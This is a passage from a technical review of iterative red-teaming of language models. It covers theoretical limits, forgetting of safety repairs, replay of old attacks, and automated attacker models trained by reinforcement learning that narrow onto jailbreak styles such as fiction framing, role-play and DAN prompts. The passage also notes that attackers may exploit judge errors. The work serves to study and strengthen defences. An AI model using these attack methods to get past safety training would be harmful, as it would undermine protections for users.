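| Two layers, error at most | $543\varepsilon^3$ | 54% | 0.054% |
| Worst case for two layers | $\varepsilon^3/2$ | 0.05% | 0.00005% |

The two-layer guarantee is worthless at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and becomes better than the guarantee for three models only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 2 percent. The proof ensures that two layers beat the worst case of a single layer only when $\varepsilon$ is below 1 in 4,344. The advantage holds in theory, but it offers little reassurance about learners with error rates of several percent. A third layer would need 27 rounds, but the longest experiment that Shirali and colleagues knew of, by Wallace and colleagues, ran for 20.

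### Simulated loops

To see how often loops get stuck, Shirali and colleagues simulated them without human annotators. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny pictures, and kept only the pictures it classified correctly, so they knew a perfect model existed. In each round, they trained a new model and then gave more weight to the pictures it got wrong. Over 100 runs of 25 rounds each, the vote's average error levelled off above zero. In 50 runs with sentence pairs from SNLI, a language inference dataset, the error fluctuated more but also did not reach zero.

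They conclude that runs that do well or badly continue to do so, because the spread between runs hardly changed from round to round. Their figures don't support this well. In the image runs, the correlation between the vote's error in round four and its error after 25 rounds was only 0.18, which is not statistically significant.

A better predictor of a run's final error was how closely the run resembled the worst case in the proof, where any error shared by two models is also an error of the vote. The correlation between this resemblance and the final error was 0.46 in the image runs, measured in round four, and 0.68 in the language runs, measured in round six. The mechanism in the proof therefore seems to occur in practice, although most of the variation between runs has other causes.

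The models were very small, with 40,000 and 120,000 adjustable parameters. The simulated annotators could only return examples from a fixed dataset, so the experiment tests what reweighting known examples can achieve, not whether people would discover new ones.

### Why human attackers still made progress after three rounds

Wallace and colleagues' model improved over 20 rounds. This is consistent with the three-round limit, because the theorem shows only that progress can stall, and it may stall at a very low error rate. After 20 rounds, their model still got about 16 percent of the test sentences wrong. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.16, the worst-case floor would be about 0.3 percent, so the model would have had plenty of room to improve.

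Rounds in the theory are also much larger than the ones Wallace and colleagues ran. In the theory, annotators supply every error in each round, in the right proportions. Wallace and colleagues collected about 550 sentences per round, so it might take many of their rounds to match one round in the theory. The theory also keeps $\varepsilon$ fixed, whereas a real learner usually improves as its dataset grows.

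Developers who release a single model instead of a vote among the models get a weaker guarantee. If the ordinary data and each round's attacks are mixed in equal shares, ordinary data make up all of the first model's training data, half of the second's and a third of the third's. The allowed error on ordinary inputs therefore grows from $\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$ to $3\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it reaches 100% by the tenth model, which leaves no guarantee. In practice, developers usually keep a much larger share of ordinary data, but performance on ordinary inputs can still get worse. For example, the filter that Dinan and colleagues retrained three times raised more false alarms on ordinary Wikipedia comments.

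Shirali and colleagues point out that assuming ideal annotators makes their negative results stronger, since real people miss errors. Real attackers might do better in one way, however. The worst case depends on annotators reporting the shared message only as often as it occurs among the errors. A person paid for each success might notice that the message always works and submit it repeatedly, until the learner could no longer ignore it.

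### When retraining stops changing the model

A loop may also settle before reaching any mathematical floor. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews the theory of models that influence the data they later learn from. For example, a forecast of light traffic on a road can draw drivers there, making the forecast wrong. A model is *stable* if it is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Retraining then leaves it unchanged, even though a different model might do better once in use. The paper compares stable models to echo chambers.

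Repeated retraining is sure to converge to a stable model if the data respond only weakly to changes in the model and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex. Strongly convex means roughly that the function curves upwards like a bowl with a single lowest point. Under these conditions, each round shrinks the remaining distance to the stable model by at least a constant factor. If the factor is one half, at most about 3 percent of the distance is left after five rounds. The loss functions of neural networks generally aren't strongly convex.

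Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss recommendations and forecasts, but red-team data also depend on the model, because people submit attacks that work against it. If another round of retraining leaves the chat filter unchanged, the current attacks no longer give its developers a reason to change it, though different attackers might.

### Measuring what a defender has forgotten

Safety training that uses reinforcement learning can make forgetting more likely than the theory assumes. An attacker model may write new attacks at every step, and the old ones drop out of the training data completely unless the developers save them.

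Yu and colleagues define a *forgetting statistic* for this situation. Let $H_{t_0}$ be the set of attacks that succeeded at an earlier step $t_0$, and let $\text{ASR}_t(x)$ be the probability that attack $x$ succeeds against the defender at step $t$. Then

$$F(t_0, t) = \text{average over } x \in H_{t_0} \text{ of } \big[\text{ASR}_t(x) - \text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big].$$

The defender counts as having forgotten if $F$ exceeds a small positive tolerance, meaning it is now more vulnerable to the old attacks than when they first worked.

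This definition can miss substantial forgetting. Suppose an attack works 80 percent of the time when the attacker finds it, 5 percent after retraining, and 60 percent some months later. The defender has lost most of the repair, yet $F$ is −0.2, which counts as no forgetting. Subtracting the rate just after retraining from the final rate would give +0.55, which is a better measure of whether the repair has lasted.

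Yu and colleagues report the success rate of replayed attacks instead of $F$ itself. They took 4,000 attacks saved around each of three training steps and replayed them against the final defender, a 7-billion-parameter model. One version of the defender had trained only on new attacks, while the other had also trained on a selection of old ones.

| When the attacks were saved | Success without replay in training | Success with replay in training |
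|---|---|---|
| Around step 100 | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| Around step 200 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Around step 300, the end of training | 12.8% | 8.1% |

Without replay, the oldest attacks worked almost twice as often as the newest, which is consistent with the defender forgetting. With replay, an attack's age made little difference. The defender trained with replay also answered more harmless requests on one test (94 percent against 90), so it was not just refusing more of everything.

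These results come from a single training run of each version. They also don't show that the defender ever resisted the oldest attacks, since nobody reports replaying those attacks soon after the defender trained on them. Only 8 to 13 percent of the newest attacks worked a second time, even though they had first succeeded against nearly the same defender, so many of them had probably succeeded by luck.

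The comparison also favours the defender with replay, because the test attacks came from the same archive as its training material and it could have memorised some of them. New attacks from old attackers make a fairer test, which Yu and colleagues ran on their full system. No more than 1.88 percent of attacks from saved copies of the attacker succeeded against defenders from later rounds. This suggests that the defender had retained more than memorised prompts, although an old attacker's typical attacks are easier to resist than a selection of its successful ones.

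### Choosing which old attacks to replay

Developers can avoid the choice by training on everything collected so far, as Dinan and colleagues did. Systems that generate thousands of attacks per training run usually replay a sample.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, train one language model to play both attacker and defender. Attacks that the defender handles badly go into a pool, and each one, $i$, receives a priority score:

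$$(1 - \bar{r}_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_i$ is the defender's latest reward on that attack, from 0 for complete failure to 1 for a safe reply. $N$ is the size of the pool, $n_i$ is the number of times the attack has been replayed, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours attacks that still work, and the second favours attacks the defender has rarely revisited. Once the reward on an attack reaches a threshold, the system treats the attack as solved and removes it.

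Removing solved attacks saves computation, but the model is then no longer protected against forgetting how to resist them. A single safe reply may also be luck, since an attack that works 40 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing one replay. Yu and colleagues criticise the scheme on these grounds. In their own pool, they count each attack's successes and failures, gradually discount old results, and drop an attack only after at least two failed replays. Even this rule will discard some attacks that still work, because the 40 percent attack fails twice in a row 36 percent of the time.

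Both pools select individual attacks, which makes them more like boosting than like the theory's mixtures of whole batches. In the worst case with 800 messages, the shared message survives because it is only 5 percent of every batch. A pool weighted towards attacks that still work would keep replaying that message until the learner had to handle it correctly. This is a reason to expect replay to help with persistent failures as well as forgotten ones, although the pool can contain only attacks that someone has already found.

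Replaying old attacks in training seems to help more against unfamiliar attacks when the saved attacks are varied. When Yu and colleagues trained a defender with replay but without their method for varying the attacks, 17.8 percent of a standard set of harmful jailbreak prompts succeeded, compared with 19.8 percent for an earlier system without replay. In their full system, which saves a wider range of attacks, removing replay raised the rate from 6.8 to 16 percent.

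Developers can also store repairs outside the model. In *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one agent attacks a guardrail, which is a separate filter around a language model, and another agent adds rules against each successful attack. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so new rules can't overwrite its old skills. However, the guardrail blocked only 45 percent of jailbreaks, so a system may still be easy to attack even if its repairs last.

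### Stalling without forgetting

In other recent experiments, defenders kept their old skills, but their further progress varied. *DARWIN* (2026) trained a guardrail against an attacker that kept acquiring strategies. Later versions of the guardrail resisted earlier attackers better, and between checkpoints 50 and 200, the success rate of attack families left out of training fell from 54 to 26 percent. When training used a fixed pool of strategies instead, 49 percent of those attacks still succeeded.

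*FORK* (2026) describes a loop that levelled off. It alternated four updates of an attacker with four updates of a guardrail, then tested every attacker against every guardrail. The attack success rate, averaged over the attackers, fell from 51.0 to 36.5 percent after the first guardrail update and to 32.7 percent after the second, but was no lower after two more. The guardrail's performance didn't steadily get worse, so forgetting is not an obvious explanation, although forgotten repairs could have offset new gains. The attacker still improved slightly against each current guardrail, but each improvement amounted to between one and three of the 65 test cases, which were also used in training.

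The guardrail in *FORK* stalled after its third version, but that is probably a coincidence. The theorem is about votes among models and a worst case, so it doesn't predict that a single guardrail will stop improving at 33 percent.

A drop in robustness between commercial releases can also look like forgetting. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness to a matched set of attacks improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but most of that gain disappeared in Fable 5.1. A company may change much more than safety training between releases, so this result can't show that the model forgot its defences. It is still a good reason to repeat old attacks on every new version.

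## Automated attackers over many rounds, and how they narrow

A model can retain every fix from earlier rounds and still fail on an attack that nobody has tried. An attacker model can write thousands of attacks in a round, which seems to make premise 4, that the attackers can find what remains, easier to satisfy. But developers usually train such a model on whatever succeeds, so once it has one reliable method, it gets no extra reward for finding a second.

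### Four rounds of MART

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2024) retrained an attacker model and a target model in turn for four rounds. Both started as the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The researchers compiled about 2,400 harmful prompts by hand, each with a category of harm and a style of attack. They set aside about 700 for testing and used the rest to teach the attacker to turn one prompt into another of the same category and style.

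In each round, the attacker received prompts that had worked in the previous round and wrote similar ones. The target answered them, and two scoring models rated each answer for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training data for the attacker. The target trained on its own answers that scored well on both safety and helpfulness.

Most loops train the target model on the attacks that succeed against it. But in MART, the target usually learned nothing from a prompt that succeeded every time, because there was no good answer to train on. Ge and colleagues partly made up for this in the first round by also collecting answers the target gave after reading a safety instruction. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each prompt to find more good ones.

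The table gives the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer, according to the safety model.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the hand-made collection | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's test prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| Written by the attacker in that round | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

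The paper's headline result is the 84.7 percent fall in the top row, but that test was not independent of the attacker, because its prompts came from the same collection the attacker had learned to imitate. The safety model that scored the test had also selected the training data. When people rated the answers, the share rated unsafe fell by 53.7 percent, from 17.2 to 8.0 percent.

The gap may have arisen because the target learned to write answers that the safety model scores as safe. The safety model also seems to overcount harm in unsafe models and undercount it in safer ones, which would exaggerate any improvement and could also explain the gap. Before training, it flagged almost twice as many of the target's answers as people did, and afterwards it flagged fewer than they did. It also flagged only about half as many answers as people did for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had not trained on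 its scores.

The fairest test in the paper uses Anthropic's prompts and human raters, since neither was involved in the rounds of attack and retraining. Unsafe answers fell from 12.1 to 4.9 percent, a drop of about 60 percent. Training against the attacker therefore protected the target from some prompts that the attacker had never imitated. But these prompts were fixed, and a live attacker who can adapt may do better.

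The attacker kept pace for one round and then fell behind. Once only about a tenth of its prompts worked, Ge and colleagues found it hard to collect enough training data for another round. They suggested adding people or other automated methods.

The attacker found little in this late round, which could mean that the target had become robust or that the attacker had run out of variations. The second is plausible because the attacker's task was always to write something similar to a prompt that had already worked, and it got no reward for trying a new style. The target also still had failures to find, since people judged 8 percent of its answers to the held-out prompts unsafe.

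Two later schemes, SEAS (2024) and MTSA (2025), also alternated between attacker and target. SEAS ran for three rounds, and MTSA extended the approach to multi-turn conversations, which MART had left for future work. Both papers reported a stronger attacker and a safer target.

### Retraining the attacker after each repair

An attacker can keep a high success rate for longer if it learns again from each new version of the target. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as the attacker. They gave it a description of one of 14 categories of unsafe content and asked for thousands of prompts, without suggesting any strategies. A prompt counted as successful only if all five of the target's answers to it were unsafe.

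They trained the attacker by *direct preference optimisation*, which takes pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Each pair held a successful prompt and an unsuccessful one, and the researchers first removed near-copies from the successful prompts. After each round of safety training on the target, they trained the attacker again on new attacks against the updated target. The table compares the trained attacker with one that received no training. The topic figures are the average number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful prompts in a category.

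| | Original target | After one round of safety training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, untrained attacker | 21.1% | 17.5% | 13.7% |
| Success, retrained attacker | 48.4% | 42.1% | 39.4% |
| Topics, untrained attacker | 196 | 182 | 165 |
| Topics, retrained attacker | 321 | 302 | 306 |

The untrained attacker's success rate fell by about a third, and the retrained attacker's by about a fifth. A developer who tested only with the untrained attacker would have seen a 14 percent success rate and missed that a trained one could reach 39 percent. Two rounds are too few to show whether the retrained attacker would eventually have fallen behind, as the one in MART did.

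The number of topics stayed high, but an attacker can apply one trick to hundreds of topics. The attacks also showed signs of narrowing when Hu and colleagues trained the attacker on a random sample of successful attacks without removing near-copies. The success rate against the original target rose to 56.2 percent, while the number of topics fell slightly, from 196 to 182. Training on more than 3,000 examples per category also made the attacker worse at categories it hadn't trained on. The researchers attributed this to overfitting to the strategies that suited the training categories.

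### An archive that grows and one that doesn't

Retraining an attacker changes both its skill and its stock of strategies. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) changed only the stock. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with fixed weights, drew on an archive of written strategies to write requests meant to lead an AI agent into breaking a written policy, such as a $500 limit on transfers. The defender was a guard model with 14 billion parameters that checked each action the agent proposed against the policy.

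The Amazon researchers trained the guard for ten rounds in each of two runs. In one run, the archive stayed at its original 18 strategies. In the other, they derived new strategies from the results of earlier attacks and tested each one in training scenarios before adding it. That archive grew to 25 strategies, an average of less than one new strategy per round.

They then tested each guard on the same stored set of human-reviewed requests. The table gives the share of attacks that led to a forbidden action.

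| Test scenarios | Untrained guard | Fixed archive | Growing archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 19.6% | 10.8% | 8.2% |
| From groups not used in training | 17.1% | 9.2% | 7.9% |

On the familiar scenarios, about three quarters of the improvement came from training against the original 18 strategies. The extra benefit of the growing archive was statistically significant on those scenarios but could have been chance on the unfamiliar ones.

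The new strategies may not have taught the guard to notice anything it had been missing. The guard had five levels of response, and only the strongest blocked an action. On familiar scenarios, the growing archive's guard blocked 15 attacks that got past the fixed archive's guard, but the fixed archive's guard had asked for verification in 13 of those cases. When Shang and colleagues counted such a request as a block, the fixed archive's guard missed one fewer attack than the growing archive's guard on each set of scenarios.

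This is weak evidence that new strategies matter, from a single run of each version. The stored test requests can't show whether an attacker with all 25 strategies would have beaten the fixed archive's guard more often. Testing that would bear more directly on premise 4.

### How training for success narrows an attacker

Many recent attackers learn by *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. In Tava's experiments, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each harmful request. An attack $i$ earned a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the judge marked it as successful and 0 if not. Its *advantage* was

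$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Training makes the words of an attack with a positive advantage more likely and those of an attack with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 attacks succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the attacker nothing.

Suppose half of a group's attacks succeed. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The 16 attacks might divide like this:

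| Strategy | Attacks | Successes | Failures | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting the request as fiction | 10 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Asking for a translation | 5 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Role-play | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Role-play worked every time the attacker tried it, but training reinforces fiction twice as much because fiction appeared ten times. Fiction will then be more common in the next group and account for more of its successes. A strategy that doesn't appear in the group of 16 gets no direct reinforcement, however well it would have worked.

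More generally, let $p_k$ be the share of attacks that use strategy $k$, $s_k$ its success rate and $\bar{s}$ the attacker's overall success rate. The average push towards strategy $k$ is then roughly proportional to

$$p_k\,(s_k - \bar{s}).$$

Training makes the attacker less likely to use any strategy that succeeds less often than the attacker's average. Once that average reaches 60 percent, training discourages a strategy that works half the time, even though a defender would badly need to know about it. This is a simplification, because training adjusts a language model's probabilities for words, and strategies that share wording can become more or less likely together.

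GRPO normally includes two restraints. One removes the incentive for large changes in a single update, and the other penalises the attacker for drifting from the model it started from. They can slow the narrowing, but neither rewards the attacker for finding different ways to succeed.

### Thriller plots and an unprepared defender

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, describe AdvGRPO, a Microsoft system that trains both an attacker and a defender with GRPO. They first trained the attacker alone, then alternated between the two every ten steps, for up to 500 steps. They gave the attacker this head start because the defender dominated when both started from scratch, since deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new strategies.

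The attackers became very effective. One with 14 billion parameters raised its single-message success rate against GPT-4.1 from 23 to 79 percent on a held-out set of requests. But nearly all of its sampled attacks presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel, whether it concerned identity theft or spreading fake news. Encouraging more random word choice mostly changed the story's setting. The researchers also report a loss of variety in co-training, although the attacks they print come from attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1.

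They tested the co-trained defenders on four collections of harmful prompts. One, DAN, is named after "Do Anything Now", a well-known type of jailbreak that tells the model to play a character without rules. The table gives attack success rates for a 7-billion-parameter defender and published results for AdvGame, an earlier co-training method, on the same base model.

| Test | Before training | AdvGRPO, 7-billion attacker | AdvGRPO, 14-billion attacker | AdvGame |
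|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% | 10.3% |

With the larger attacker, success fell by at least three quarters on the first three tests but by only 39 percent on DAN. In AdvGame, the same base model learned to resist these prompts much better. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of attacks in training may explain the weakness. This explanation fits the mechanism, but they didn't test it by training a defender on more varied attacks, and AdvGame differs in other ways too. The attacker's strength also matters, since the larger one produced a safer defender on all four tests.

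They kept the version of the defender from the point where the attacker's reward levelled off, because neither side improved after that and further training risked overfitting the defender to the attacker's narrow range of attacks. Judged by the reward alone, the loop had converged, but about a quarter of the DAN prompts still worked.

### Variety falls while success rises

Tava tracked the decline round by round in three training runs of 12 rounds each. Each round updated the attacker twice and the defender once. The table's variety figures are attack diversity retention, the spread of the attacks as a share of the untrained attacker's spread. The success figures are the share of 26 test requests on which the first attack worked against an untrained copy of the defender.

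| | Start | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety, run 1 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Variety, run 2 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Variety, run 3 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Success, run 1 | 4% | 42% | 92% | 85% |
| Success, run 2 | 0% | 4% | 38% | 58% |
| Success, run 3 | 0% | 35% | 58% | 77% |

In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell, reaching 1.66 in run 2 after two updates. An attacker that grows more varied early on may therefore still narrow later. Of the untrained attacker's 20 successful attacks, 13 asked for the harmful content in another format and none used fiction or a hypothetical. In the last three updates, fiction and hypotheticals made up 63 percent of successes across the runs. The attacker's instructions mentioned no strategies, so this shift came from training alone.

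Tava stopped at 12 rounds, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that variety had fallen clearly below the threshold of 0.75 in all three runs. Variety had also risen at times before that, recovering from 0.66 to 0.83 at one stage in run 1, so stopping after a low reading could exaggerate the decline. The overall trend is harder to dismiss, because all three runs ended close together after a long fall.

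Those runs couldn't show whether the defender's retraining had caused the narrowing. A defender that learns to block one attack after another might leave the attacker with fewer that work. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this by training three attackers. The first faced a defender that never changed. The second and third each faced a retrained defender, but the third attacker learned at half the usual rate. An iteration here is one update to the attacker.

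| | Retrained defender | Fixed defender | Retrained defender, slower attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Variety at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker with a fixed defender narrowed first, so an attacker can narrow even when the defender doesn't change. By iteration 24, the attacker facing a retrained defender had narrowed about as much. The slower attacker kept more variety but was less successful.

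Tava concludes that retraining the defender delayed the narrowing by about six iterations. Variety first dropped below 0.75 at iteration 10 with the fixed defender and at iteration 16 with the retrained one. The estimate is based on one run of each kind, and earlier runs make it look too high. Those runs also retrained the defender, and variety first dropped below 0.75 at updates 10, 11 and 12, so the new run with retraining may have been unusually slow to narrow. The two attackers' variety scores also already differed by 0.16 at iteration 2, before the first defender update.

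Other records from the experiments support the idea that the reward causes the narrowing. In the three earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks at all 72 updates. In the later experiment, attacks that most resembled a previous success for the same request worked 10 to 14 percentage points more often than the rest. This advantage was about the same whether or not the defender had just changed, which suggests that the brief retraining (about 12 optimisation steps each time) gave the defender little specific protection against attacks like those that had already succeeded.

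With the retrained defender, the most common four-word opening grew from at most 16 percent of training attacks around iterations 7 to 11 to more than 83 percent by the end. In the last six iterations, attacks with that opening succeeded 62 percent of the time, and all other attacks succeeded 52 percent of the time. The attacker had therefore almost stopped using approaches that still worked about half the time, as the formula for the push towards a strategy predicts.

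Nobody measured whether an update made the successful attacks themselves more likely, so that step in the explanation is unconfirmed. In the three earlier runs, strategies that were over-represented among the successes didn't reliably become more common in the next batch. But the strategy labels are crude, and attacks with the same label also grew more alike.

Both studies relied on one judge and one sentence encoder, with no human check of either. If the judge too often marks replies to fictional requests as harmful, the attacker may have learned to exploit the judge's errors instead of the defender's weaknesses. A different encoder might also measure more or less variety in the same attacks. The models were small and exchanged single messages, so the results may not apply to the much larger attackers that AI companies now train.

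### A quiet round from a narrow attacker

In Tava's experiments, the attackers came to use fewer strategies but kept succeeding, because the lightly trained defenders never caught up. Premise 4 is at risk when a defender does learn to resist the strategy the attackers use most.

Suppose the defender now refuses every request presented as fiction, while the attacker uses fiction in all but one attack in 1,000. The remaining attacks use role-play, which still works half the time. One round in Tava's set-up contains two batches of 1,536 attacks, and a batch would produce 0.77 successes on average:

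$$1{,}536 \times 0.001 \times 0.5 \approx 0.77$$

About 46 percent of batches would contain no successes. Against the same defender, an attacker that used role-play in one attack out of ten would find about 77 successes in a batch of the same size. Developers would learn about the defender's resistance to fiction from the low success rate, but almost nothing about its resistance to role-play.

The attacker might also be unable to recover, because Tava's procedure skips an update unless at least 64 attacks have a non-zero advantage, which requires a success in at least four groups of 16. In this example, fewer than one batch in 100 would meet that condition, and the procedure ends the run after six skipped updates in a row. GRPO would otherwise favour a lone success strongly, since one success among 16 attacks has an advantage of about 3.9. Lowering the minimum would let the attacker learn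 from rarer successes, but from very few examples.

Developers can't tell from the success rate how narrow the attacker has become. By iteration 24, all three attackers in Tava's later experiment could break every comparable test request within eight attempts, regardless of their variety scores. A Good-Turing estimate doesn't help either, since it covers only what this attacker can find. Developers therefore need to record which strategies the attacker is still trying, including in its failed attacks. If nearly all the attacks use one strategy, a round that finds little is evidence that the defender resists that strategy.

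Developers can learn more by testing the defender with attackers that had no part in its training. The DAN prompts exposed a weakness in AdvGRPO's defender that the plateau in reward had hidden. If several independent attackers also fail, and each has had time to adapt to the current defender, the remaining failures are more likely to be hard to find.

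## Attempts to keep automated attackers varied

Researchers have tried to keep attackers from settling on a few kinds of attack by rewarding unfamiliar wording or attacks that fill gaps in a list of strategies, and by pitting the attacker against a defender that keeps learning. Any of these can make a batch of attacks look more varied. They help with premise 4, that the attackers can find what remains, only if the variety includes strategies that nobody supplied at the start, or if the defender becomes harder to attack from outside the loop. Variety may also lower the attacker's success rate, since the attacker has to try methods that work less well.

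### Rewarding unfamiliar text

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* gave its attacker a bonus for prompts unlike those it had already written. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, turned the idea into a penalty. They compare each successful attack with a pool of earlier successes, using self-BLEU for the wording and cosine similarity for the embeddings. Each similarity score $s$ then costs the attacker

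$$y(s) = e^{ks} - 1, \qquad k = \ln(11/6).$$

A score of 1 costs 0.83 and a score of 0.5 costs 0.35, so the penalty grows faster than the similarity does. (The printed formulas give similarity a minus sign, which would reward repetition, but the text makes clear that more similar prompts should lose more.)

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI had the attacker make a series of attempts and rewarded each one for differing from those before it (*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

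Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker can collect such bonuses by rephrasing one trick, and their comparison with MAGIC, an earlier co-trained attacker, supports this. MAGIC reached only about half as many cells of their grid as their own attacker, yet the average cosine similarity between attacks was almost the same for both, at 0.331 and 0.326. A bonus for distance between embeddings would therefore have been nearly the same for both.

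The 196 prompts that the curiosity-driven attacker found against Llama 2 may have used many strategies or only a few. The target also stayed fixed while the attacker searched, so the result can't show whether varied wording produces a better defender.

### Filling a grid

Rainbow Teaming, a method by Samvelyan and colleagues, keeps attacks varied by having them compete only with attacks that share their category of harm and style of attack. Each such combination has a slot in an archive. The search picks a prompt from the archive and a slot to fill, and a language model rewrites, or "mutates", the prompt to fit that slot. If the new prompt isn't too similar to the original, the target model answers it, and a judge compares the answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in the slot. The slot goes to whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer.

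A highly effective role-play prompt therefore can't replace a mediocre one written in slang, because the two are never compared. Under the reinforcement learning described in the previous section, role-play prompts would have replaced the slang ones.

Switching on the filter against near-copies lowered the attack success rate by only seven percentage points. But the search can't add new attack styles to its original ten. Samvelyan and colleagues' retraining experiment also drew its training and test prompts from the same grid, so it doesn't show how well the retrained model would resist attacks from outside that grid.

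### A moving opponent

Training the defender might also keep the attacker varied. Once the defender learns to resist the attacker's most common strategy, that strategy succeeds less often than the attacker's average, so training starts to make the attacker use it less. In principle, this pushes the attacker towards other strategies without a bonus for variety.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to play both attacker and defender, so that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Yu and colleagues quote figures for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method, called Self-RedTeam. The success rate of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts fell from 70 to 44 percent, but the rate for the DAN prompts hardly changed, from 32.7 to 32.3 percent. AdvGame, which trains separate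 attacker and defender models, did much better on DAN in the previous section's comparison. Neither result measures how many strategies the attackers used.

Tan and colleagues provide the most direct test of what training against a defender that keeps changing adds. Their system trains an attacker, a defender and an evaluator in turn, with the attacker training for 200 steps at a time. The attacker started with 1,800 seed prompts, made from 200 harmful requests and worked examples of nine techniques for disguising them. It earned more for beating several different defenders, and a further reward only if its prompt kept the original meaning.

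They then removed the loop, so that the attacker trained alone, or the penalty for similarity, or both. The diversity score in the table is 1 minus the average of the two similarity measures over 1,000 attacks, so 0 means the attacks are essentially identical. The last two columns give success rates against a weakly protected model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, and a better protected one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

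| Training | Diversity score | Success, weaker model | Success, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Loop only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

(The paper's text gives 2.8 percent for the last entry, which seems to be the figure from the row above.)

Removing the loop lowered the score by 0.43, while removing the penalty lowered it by only 0.07. Without either, the attacker repeated fixed templates, which worked almost every time against the weaker model and almost never against the stronger one. Variety therefore lowered the success rate by about 13 percentage points against the weaker model and raised it by about 6 against the stronger one, so testing only the weaker model would suggest that variety makes attackers worse.

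These results seem to conflict with Tava's, where retraining the defender delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. The results may differ because Tava's defender learned less. It received only brief retraining, so its attacker was under little pressure to find new attacks. Tan and colleagues trained their defender much more heavily, and over ten iterations the attack success rate on JailbreakBench, a standard test, fell from 31.5 to 4.6 percent for the 14-billion-parameter version. They also used several targets at once, and a prompt that must work on several models can't rely on a weakness specific to one. Neither group tested whether these differences explain the results.

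The defender's improvement on JailbreakBench is evidence of protection from outside attacks, since those prompts weren't used in the loop. But JailbreakBench is a fixed set, and Tan and colleagues didn't test a defender trained against one of the less varied attackers, so variety may have contributed little to the improvement. They also didn't record whether the attacker went beyond its nine techniques. The diversity score can't show this, because it uses the same two measures as the penalty and covers only the text. An attacker could score high by wording a single technique in many different ways.

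The reward also depended on the evaluator, which sorted replies into unsafe answers, plain refusals and safe, useful answers. By the end of training, the 14-billion-parameter evaluator was right 98 percent of the time, but the 4-billion-parameter one only 56 percent. An attacker trained with such an inaccurate evaluator may be learning which replies the evaluator misclassifies.

### A bonus for empty cells

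Yu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that also learns, and used a grid to keep the attacks varied. The attacker names a cell in the 12-by-10 grid, whose styles come from Rainbow Teaming, and rewrites a request to match. It earns a reward when the defender gives an unsafe answer or refuses a harmless request. The reward for refusals discourages the defender from refusing everything. The attacker also earns a bonus for attacks that spread the archive of past successes more evenly across the grid.

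Let $H$ be the entropy of the archive, $n$ the number of attacks in it, and $p_b$ the share in cell $b$. Adding one attack to a cell that already holds several changes the entropy by about

$$g_b \approx \frac{-\ln p_b - H}{n}.$$

The gain is positive only if the cell's share is below $e^{-H}$, so adding an attack to a crowded cell lowers the entropy. The raw gain shrinks as the $n$ in the denominator grows, because one more attack changes the proportions of a larger archive less, even in a neglected cell. The reward for beating the defender doesn't shrink, so the bonus would soon be too small to affect what the attacker learns.

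To prevent this, Yu and colleagues divide each gain by the best gain available from any cell at that moment:

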